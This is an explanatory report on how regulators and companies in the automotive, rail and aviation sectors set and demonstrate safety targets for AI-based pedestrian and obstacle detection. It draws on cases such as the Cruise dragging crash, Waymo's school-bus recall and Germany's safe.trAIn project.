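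Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios one by one. To find the unknown ones, they have to search with long drives and varied simulations, and then argue that few enough remain. They choose their own target for what counts as few enough, and demonstrating that they have met a low target takes the enormous mileages calculated earlier.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to vehicle functions that use AI. (A PAS is a specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Engineers set safety requirements for the data as well as the network, argue that the network's remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor it in service. The lack of umbrellas in the JAAD images would therefore itself be a safety problem, which engineers would be expected to find before training begins.

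UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American organisation UL, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman, who warned about the heavy tail of rare surprises, led the drafting. A company that follows the standard writes a safety case and has an independent assessor examine it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, which the company can use as ready-made defeaters. The company also defines *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether each claim still holds. For a claim about construction workers, the indicator might be how many of every thousand workers in the recordings the system failed to detect. If that number exceeds its limit, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt.

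None of the four standards sets a maximum miss rate, so two companies could follow all of them and still hold their detectors to very different limits.

### A braking test with no second chance

The American Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and people. Its full text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes direct tests for missed pedestrians.

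| What the mannequin does | Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks in from the right | adult | 10 to 60 km/h | daylight and darkness |
| Runs in from the left | adult | 10 to 60 km/h | daylight |
| Walks out from behind parked cars | child | 10 to 50 km/h | daylight |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | adult | 10 to 55 km/h | daylight and darkness |
| Walks ahead of the car in the same direction | adult | 10 to 65 km/h | daylight and darkness |

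The car fails if it touches the mannequin. In the child test, parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the centre of the car's path, a distance the child walks in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 22 metres in that time and needs nearly 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². That leaves about 0.6 seconds to detect the child, confirm the track and apply the brakes, so a car with Uber's one-second delay would fail.

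Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs. The agency refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), arguing that avoiding all contact was practicable and met the need for safety. A car that hits the mannequin in one run out of five on average would pass a five-in-seven test 85% of the time, but complete seven runs without contact 21% of the time. NHTSA also set no limit on the number of tests, and it may choose any speed in the range.

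FMVSS 127 allows no misses, but it covers only a narrow set of conditions. The track is dry, the air is clear, and the car never drives towards a low sun. The child mannequin appears only in daylight. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux, so the tests leave out dusk and lit streets. A car that passes in darkness would probably do well in those conditions too, but a handful of passes with a standard mannequin is little evidence that the car will detect people who look different.

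Two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A car could pass both and still brake needlessly for other objects, such as postboxes.

Carmakers have to comply from 1 September 2029, but the date may change. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the carmakers' trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed a delay until September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding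 contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment.

Two years earlier, NHTSA had been more optimistic, pointing to a car priced below the market average that had met the requirements without being designed for them. The carmakers replied that even this car hadn't avoided contact in every run of the hardest vehicle test. The new results suggest that the carmakers were right that the test is hard, though that is also a reason for them to improve. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

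Nearly all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it has to work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary programme to install it.

### Rules that require an argument

A driverless car meets too many situations for a fixed list of track tests to cover, so several governments now require a safety case that officials can examine. The broadest such rules come from the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations, which adopted them on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

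The forum adopted two versions because some countries approve each vehicle type before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under both, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. It submits a safety case and evidence of how it manages safety, which the relevant authority can review. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents and fit data recorders, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

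The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record a co-chair of the drafting group telling the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks. This lets an official ask about crouching people or fog, which no track test covers, but it also makes the outcome depend on the official's skill. For example, an authority that accepted SMIRK's overall miss rate of 3.2% without asking for separate figures would have overlooked the construction worker.

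The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The recitals on EUR-Lex give the complexity of these systems as the reason for this approach. The rules also suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. The suggested limit is stricter than the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which at the same speed is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours.

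The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government will authorise vehicles against these principles and has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, it can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

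The UN and British benchmarks are both stricter than Waymo's, which is the average driver. But official crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so nobody can look up how often careful drivers hit pedestrians. If they killed half as many pedestrians per mile as the average American driver, a fleet would need about 2.7 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it matched them, twice the earlier figure. An authority will therefore have to judge most of the case on other evidence.

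No US federal rule requires a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, none of which covers automated driving as a whole, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find problems afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the American delegate praised the UN draft in January 2026 and said her government would publish it for comment. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would require safety cases. But so far federal policy has concentrated on removing obstacles to driverless cars. In June 2026 the transport department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

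### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Waymo published its safety-case framework in 2023. Its top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The framework groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and software, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. In 2025 the company published twelve criteria for approving a software release, including the predicted risk of collisions, performance in staged emergencies and compliance with traffic rules.

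For the staged emergencies, Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In 2022 it reported that its system avoided 75% of the simulated collisions, while the model driver avoided 62.5%. The model driver is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver, and is similar to the UN and British benchmarks. But the comparison mainly tests how well a car responds to a conflict, and a system can score well even if its detector occasionally fails to find someone.

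Waymo has also hired outside auditors. In November 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety-case programme. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound process and follows it. The public learns only the auditors' general conclusion, whereas readers of the SMIRK study can examine its evidence for themselves.

Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, also publishes the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads. It rests on the claims that a truck drives proficiently when everything works, stays safe when something fails, keeps improving, withstands misuse and attack, and comes from a trustworthy organisation. Aurora completed the case for its first route before it removed the drivers, and that case is specific to the route and its conditions.

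A heavy truck has to detect people much earlier than a car does. At 65 mph, braking at 4 m/s² takes about 106 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes engage. Aurora says its lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away. That leaves a wide margin for a large or reflective object, but maximum range doesn't measure how often the system misses people. The relevant figure is the distance by which the truck has detected nearly everyone.

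Neither company publishes that figure or the miss rate, per image or per encounter, of the detector it uses on the road. They also withhold the pass marks for their release decisions and most of the test results behind those decisions. Waymo's crash record only partly substitutes for this missing information.

The companies have some good reasons not to publish detailed results. The results would help competitors, and a single miss rate can mislead when companies choose their own thresholds and test images. But a company could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence. The UN rules provide for an official to review the evidence, while American companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose.

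### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as its designers had chosen for that situation, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

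Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to one of the side cameras from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on.

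The definition of an encounter miss used so far makes this failure easy to overlook, because the approach had ended before the dragging began. The car failed to detect a person it had already hit, who was in a position that few training images would include. Pulling over is normally the safer choice after a minor collision, so the planner's rule was sensible for the situation as the software had classified it.

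Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. It estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At those rates, five million miles had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the problem, so finding it by then is weak evidence of how many other problems remained.

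Cruise's handling of the evidence did it more damage than the crash. It showed officials a video of the crash but did not make clear that the car had dragged the woman, and it left this out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a criminal case, it also admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

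A safety case relies on the company to report evidence against itself. Cruise's regulators had no independent record of what the car's cameras had captured. The UN requirement for data recorders and the British criminal penalties address this weakness, but both still depend on someone outside the company knowing what to ask for.

### When detection isn't the issue

Waymo says its car in the Santa Monica crash detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA is examining whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time, with double-parked vehicles and children nearby.

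Small differences in speed matter a great deal here. Suppose the car took half a second to start braking and then slowed at 7 m/s². It would travel about 7.4 metres while going from 17 mph to 6 mph, including the delay. A car that started at 16 mph could have stopped in that distance. This calculation assumes that the child would have appeared equally far ahead, but it shows why investigators need to examine the car's speed even when the detector worked.

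### Did the school-bus fix work?

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases. In one, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

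Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the release changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus and needed to move. Waymo said the sensors that detect people had worked throughout and that nobody had been hit. The episode is still relevant to missed pedestrians because a release that had passed Waymo's internal checks introduced a new hazard around children, and the first case Waymo knew of came a month later.

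Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA wrote to ask Waymo whether it had fixed the fault and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said five of the Austin cases had happened after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. Waymo announced a formal recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

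The evidence available by then couldn't support much confidence. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, about one every four days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, it would have needed about 125 days without a citation. It filed the recall report 23 days after completing the update, and even if there were no citations in that time, this would have shown only that the rate had fallen by about half.

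The NTSB is investigating further cases in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

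The correction may have worked but addressed only one of several causes. The recall report describes one sequence of software decisions that led a car to pass a bus. If a car can also pass because it detects the stop sign late or misidentifies which lanes have to stop, correcting that sequence would not prevent those cases. Similarly, engineers who retrain a pedestrian detector on construction workers might close the case once it detects them in daylight, even though it still misses them at night for another reason. NHTSA's query, which is meant to establish the causes, remains open.

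Waymo responded differently in 2026 to another fault, which could let its cars enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no correction ready, so it restricted freeway driving while it worked on one. Zero tolerance as a rule of conduct requires this kind of restriction. In Austin, that would have meant keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day.

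Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Excluding the summer holidays, that is about 140 days by early November, long enough to suggest a large improvement if police and schools have been recording violations as they did before. But citations don't capture every violation, and the first case Waymo found did not lead to one. Waymo could provide much stronger evidence by searching its recordings for every encounter with a stopped school bus and reporting how many there were and how often its cars drove past.

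## How do railways and aviation handle the same problem?

Trains have run without drivers, and airliners have landed on autopilot, for decades. Engineers achieved both mainly by designing the systems so that no computer had to recognise a person or object in an image. Both industries now want software that can do this, and their regulators are still deciding what evidence to accept that it is safe.

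### Keeping people off the track

Most driverless metros don't need a pedestrian detector because people can't easily reach the track. The trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) contrasts these barriers with open lines, where a driverless train would need computer vision.

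Fixed sensors can monitor places where barriers leave the track open. Nuremberg's driverless metro has no platform doors, so sensors beside the platform tracks stop the trains if somebody falls onto the track. At some British level crossings, radar and lidar check that the road between the barriers is empty before the signal lets a train through. If a sensor there stops working, the train waits. Each sensor covers the same few metres of ground for years, so engineers can test it against the background it will have in use.

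Railways can't protect a whole national network this way. Germany has more than 30,000 kilometres of railway and thousands of level crossings, and a fence doesn't stop a falling tree. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) lists research but no products for driverless trains in such unconstrained surroundings. Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains in Australia, but through areas where few people live.

### Trains that can't stop in time

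Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so trains take a long distance to stop. If a train takes two seconds to start braking and then slows at 1 m/s², a seventh of the rate used for cars in the earlier examples, it needs 84 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 441 metres from 100 km/h and almost 1,080 metres from 160 km/h.

Drivers can't see a person that far away. Tagiew and Balaji collected measurements from several countries. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person 240 metres away by day, or 400 metres away if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the distance fell below 60 metres, with or without the jacket. Under the braking assumptions above, a driver who notices a person at 240 metres can stop in time from at most 72 km/h. At 60 metres, the maximum is 33 km/h. The 450-metre range that Aurora advertises for its lidar would be just enough at 100 km/h and far too short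 at 160 km/h.

Trains can run at 160 km/h because signals keep them apart, so drivers don't have to rely on seeing the train ahead. The signalling system lets a train into a stretch of line only when no other train is there, but it can't detect a person on the track. Railways therefore accept a risk of hitting people that a car can avoid by driving slowly enough to stop within the distance known to be clear.

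Tagiew and Balaji cite accident records from one European region between 2022 and 2024, which suggest that train drivers can avoid only 28% of collisions in good visibility (confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions. If so, trains whose drivers never looked out would have only about 13% more collisions.

Detecting a person too late to stop the train is still useful because the train can sound its horn. At 100 km/h, a person 240 metres ahead has more than eight seconds to step off the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) therefore proposes a measure for comparing detection systems with each other and with human drivers. The measure could also help predict the number of accidents.

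The software must also work out which people are on the track. A train can't swerve, so someone standing two metres to the side may be safe, and a station platform may hold hundreds of people for whom the train shouldn't brake. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes one component of the German research system, a network that marks which pixels of the camera image show track. If this network marks the wrong track, the train can ignore a person whom another network has correctly detected.

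### Three European routes to approval

Anyone who makes a significant change to a European railway has to show that the risk is acceptable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* allows three ways to do this, separately or together. A company can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe, or estimate the risk explicitly.

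The rail industry has no safety standard for AI-based perception, so no code of practice is available for this purpose. Comparison with a reference system looks more promising. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the human driver can serve as that system, because the regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, used under similar operating and environmental conditions. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to a human eye.

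A lidar probably takes in different information from a train driver. A company whose system does this must show at least the same level of safety by another comparison or another of the three routes. This could discourage companies from adding a lidar that might make their trains safer, because it might also make the trains harder to approve.

The third route is to estimate the risk explicitly. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for driverless freight trains with redundant detection channels, which it assumes are statistically independent. Like Mobileye's multiplication, this method underestimates the risk if the channels tend to miss the same obstacles.

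### Integrity levels

Engineers who estimate risk also use a family of European railway standards, chiefly EN 50126, which covers a system from concept to disposal. They identify the hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, and divide that rate among the functions that prevent the hazard. The rate assigned to each function determines its *safety integrity level* (SIL).

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour |
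|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Signalling that keeps trains apart usually has to meet SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, which limits the rate of dangerous failures. Engineers can calculate this rate for electronic parts that fail at random. For mistakes in software, the level instead determines how strictly they must specify, write and check the program.

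*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added two EU-wide limits for technical systems to explicit risk estimation. A company need not reduce the risk further if a failure that could kill many people occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, or if one that could kill a few occurs at most once in ten million.

These limits suit equipment in constant use better than a detector that matters only when somebody is on the track. A system that misses 1% of people can encounter someone on the track at most once in 100,000 hours if dangerous misses are to stay within one in ten million hours. The required miss rate therefore depends on how often people trespass, which the detector's designers can't control.

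### Germany's safe.trAIn project

Siemens and its partners in safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German research project, built an example safety case for a driverless regional train. According to Zeller of Siemens, the perception system's two safety objectives were to detect people on the track, such as workers, trespassers and children at play, and to detect heavy obstacles that could injure passengers, such as trees, rocks and other trains.

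The overall target was to be as good as a driver. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the team expressed the target as a miss rate, the probability of failure when an obstacle is present, and set it at 1%. The team planned to measure it over a set of scenarios, so it would be closer to a rate of missed encounters than of missed frames.

A target of 1% is easy to test by the standards of this field. About 300 encounters without a miss would be enough if they were independent and representative of the people and obstacles on the line. The target is also lenient, since it lies at the strict end of SIL 1, the lowest level on the separate scale that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 has for functions that act only on demand.

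The 1% comes from an earlier project, ATO-Risk, and further analysis. Tagiew and Balaji say the ATO-Risk report derived its driver error rates through human reliability analysis, a theoretical method that experts consider less realistic than experiments or accident records. The 1% benchmark is therefore less certain than it appears.

### Measuring the driver

A later study, ATO-Sense, directly measured the reactions of 43 qualified train drivers in two simulators. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, which stood in for people and other objects. Each cube appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track while the train travelled at 40 to 160 km/h. The published data contain 711 reactions, with the reaction time and the remaining distance to the cube for each.

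The drivers in the simulator knew that cubes would appear, and on some routes they met one every three or four minutes. A driver in service may go months without meeting an obstacle and would probably react more slowly. A machine that matched the simulator times might therefore react faster than drivers in service.

The project report and the cleaned data set also omit the most useful number, which is how many cubes the drivers missed altogether. Without it, the experiment can't confirm or correct the 1% target. Tagiew and Balaji suggest extracting the misses from the raw data or running further experiments.

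### What evidence did safe.trAIn produce?

The safe.trAIn design uses cameras and lidar. Learned and conventional detectors run in parallel, and software monitors check them. To build the safety argument, the team listed 22 ways a learned component can undermine safety, such as wrong labels, lack of robustness and unrepresentative data. For each, engineers wrote requirements they could check, then collected evidence from reviews, measurements and tests.

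Some of the tests examined why a network gave its answer. One checked whether the "obstacle" class had learned the concepts of a vehicle on the rails and a human on the rails. The class had learned both, but with identical scores, which Zeller attributes to it relying on context that the two share. A network that relies on context might miss a person in an unfamiliar setting, and a count of correct detections could easily fail to reveal this.

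The team found suitable methods for most, but not all, of the 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that they could not show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones, or that the system is reliable in rare and difficult cases. The project didn't address the network's uncertainty or apply existing methods for detecting gradual changes in the data. The team excluded changes in the obstacles themselves, reasoning that humans won't evolve during a train's lifetime.

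These gaps matter because a detector is most likely to miss people in rare cases. The doubt about synthetic images also weakens other evidence, since the team developed the driverless system only as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to the German standards institute DIN. Zeller and Schnitzer give no measured miss rate to compare with the 1% target.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the TÜVs, German inspection bodies, assessed the concept. The project also led to a standard for describing a train's operational design domain, but its main result is a method for building the safety case and a list of what is missing.

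A second German project has run real trains on the open network by choosing an easier task. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that in 2026 Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn demonstrated a train that prepares itself for service and leaves its siding without a driver. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a Deutsche Bahn programme, explains that these trips carry no passengers and are limited to 40 km/h, and that the signalling system rules out collisions with other trains. At that speed the train needs about 84 metres to stop, well within the distance at which a driver can see a person by day.

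### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation engineers classify each possible failure by its worst likely effect. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the four classes below, plus one for failures with no effect on safety. The table adds the usual limits and the *development assurance level*, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

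| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the last figure is derived. The aim is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that limit equally among them means each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

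Aircraft designers can't rely on a calculated failure rate alone. They must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. The FAA counts a set of failures as one unless someone shows that they are independent. Under this rule, a car's camera and radar systems would count as a single system until the company had evidence that they wouldn't both miss the same pedestrian. Companies that multiply the two systems' miss rates presume that the misses are independent.

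### Why software gets a process instead of a rate

Aviation regulators don't ask for a measured failure rate for software, because testing can't confirm such low rates. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, explained in a reply to Airbus that for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" is expressed as a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A.

Under DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, engineers write requirements and derive the design and the code from them. They trace every piece of code back to a requirement and remove any code that serves none. They test each requirement and measure which parts of the program the tests exercise. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

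This process has a good record, but it can't correct a bad requirement. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The flight-control software worked as specified, but its designers had allowed one faulty sensor to make it push the nose down repeatedly.

A learned detector fits the process badly. Its program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and engineers can trace every line to the requirement "run the network". But the ability to recognise a runway or a person is in the weights, and no requirement explains why a given weight is 0.31 instead of 0.29. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, since a single image may run nearly all of it.

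### New rules for learned software

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, have been working on this gap together since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft. Under the draft, engineers would set requirements for the network's performance, its data and how they develop it, with more demanding objectives where a failure would be more serious. The draft treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting set performance thresholds, which brings measured error rates back into software approval.

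The first edition is deliberately limited to level C and below, and to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Engineers therefore couldn't use it for a component whose failure could by itself be hazardous or catastrophic. By aviation's definitions, a driverless car's failure to detect a pedestrian would be at least hazardous, so a detector with no independent backup would fall outside the standard.

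Designers can still use a level C network in a more critical function if they pair it with an independent conventional system developed to a higher level. For a runway, the conventional system could be a radio landing aid, but it is much harder to think of one that could do the same for pedestrians.

The standard is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

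EASA is developing its own requirements in parallel, centred on *learning assurance*, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the counterpart of development assurance for conventional software. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, then show that their data represent those conditions and that the network performs well on new inputs and withstands disturbances. EASA (2026) also wants evidence about labelling, explanations for users and monitoring in service. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which the Uber crash had already shown.

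EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them, in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. For systems that can operate with nobody present, EASA has only a draft concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. A company that wanted to rely on a learned detector alone would therefore have no finished European aviation rules to follow.

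### Finding the runway by camera

Airliners have long landed automatically by following radio beams from the ground. Cameras could help at airports without such beams or when satellite navigation fails. In 2020 Airbus completed a test programme called ATTOL, in which an A350 used image recognition to taxi, take off and land with test pilots on board. About 450 of the programme's roughly 500 flights collected video, and six flights tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings were perfect, they would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

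Research on runway detectors covers even easier conditions than most airline flights face. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) considers an aircraft approaching a single, clearly marked runway, fully visible in daylight and good weather. It splits the images by runway, so the detector is tested on runways that were not in its training data. SMIRK's testers similarly used pedestrian figures that were not in the training data, but only three of them.

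The camera is also only one of several sources of information. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists the present safeguards as two pilots, standard radio procedures, the instrument landing system and GPS. These safeguards may be reduced as the industry moves towards flights with one pilot, and the detector would then need stronger evidence that it is safe. The paper adds margins to the detector's boxes, much as the French researchers did for railway signals.

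A missed runway is much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian, mainly because the aircraft's software can detect the miss. The navigation system has the runway's position, so if the camera finds nothing there, the software can report a fault and the pilots can climb away and try again. Pai's taxiing aid could in principle compare its detections with an airport map too, but no map shows where a child will step into the road. A car with only one detector cannot distinguish a missed child from an empty street, so the miss can be what the FAA calls a *latent* failure, one that nobody notices when it occurs.

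### How the sectors compare

| | Control of the surroundings | Backup for the detector | Yardstick for "safe enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | barriers keep people out | usually no detector needed | failure rates for signalling and doors |
| Driverless train on an open line | signals keep other trains away, but people can get in | other sensors on the train | a human train driver |
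| Airliner landing by camera | a marked runway at a known position | pilots, radio aids, GPS and a second attempt | a failure rate for each class of severity |
| Driverless car | public streets | other sensors on the car | a careful or average human driver |

Aviation, railways and automated driving differ more in their methods than in their numerical targets, none of which is zero. Aviation aims for less than one accident from aircraft systems per ten million hours. Europe's rules for automated cars suggest at most one death per ten million hours, and its railways use the same figure for a technical failure that could kill a few people. These figures are not equivalent, because an airliner accident can kill hundreds and the railway figure applies to a single function.

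Standards based on human performance don't transfer as easily from railways to roads. A train driver's record of avoiding collisions is a weak standard for a car because trains usually can't stop in time, while an attentive car driver usually can. The 1% target for trains would also be far too lenient on a street. If a robotaxi had to brake for just one pedestrian an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every 100 hours on average.

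Road operators could control the surroundings as railways do, at least in places. A city could fence a shuttle's lane, limit its speed as Deutsche Bahn does in its sidings, or install fixed sensors at a busy crossing that hold the vehicle until they detect that the crossing is empty. Each measure reduces what the vehicle's detector must do, but also limits where the vehicle can go.
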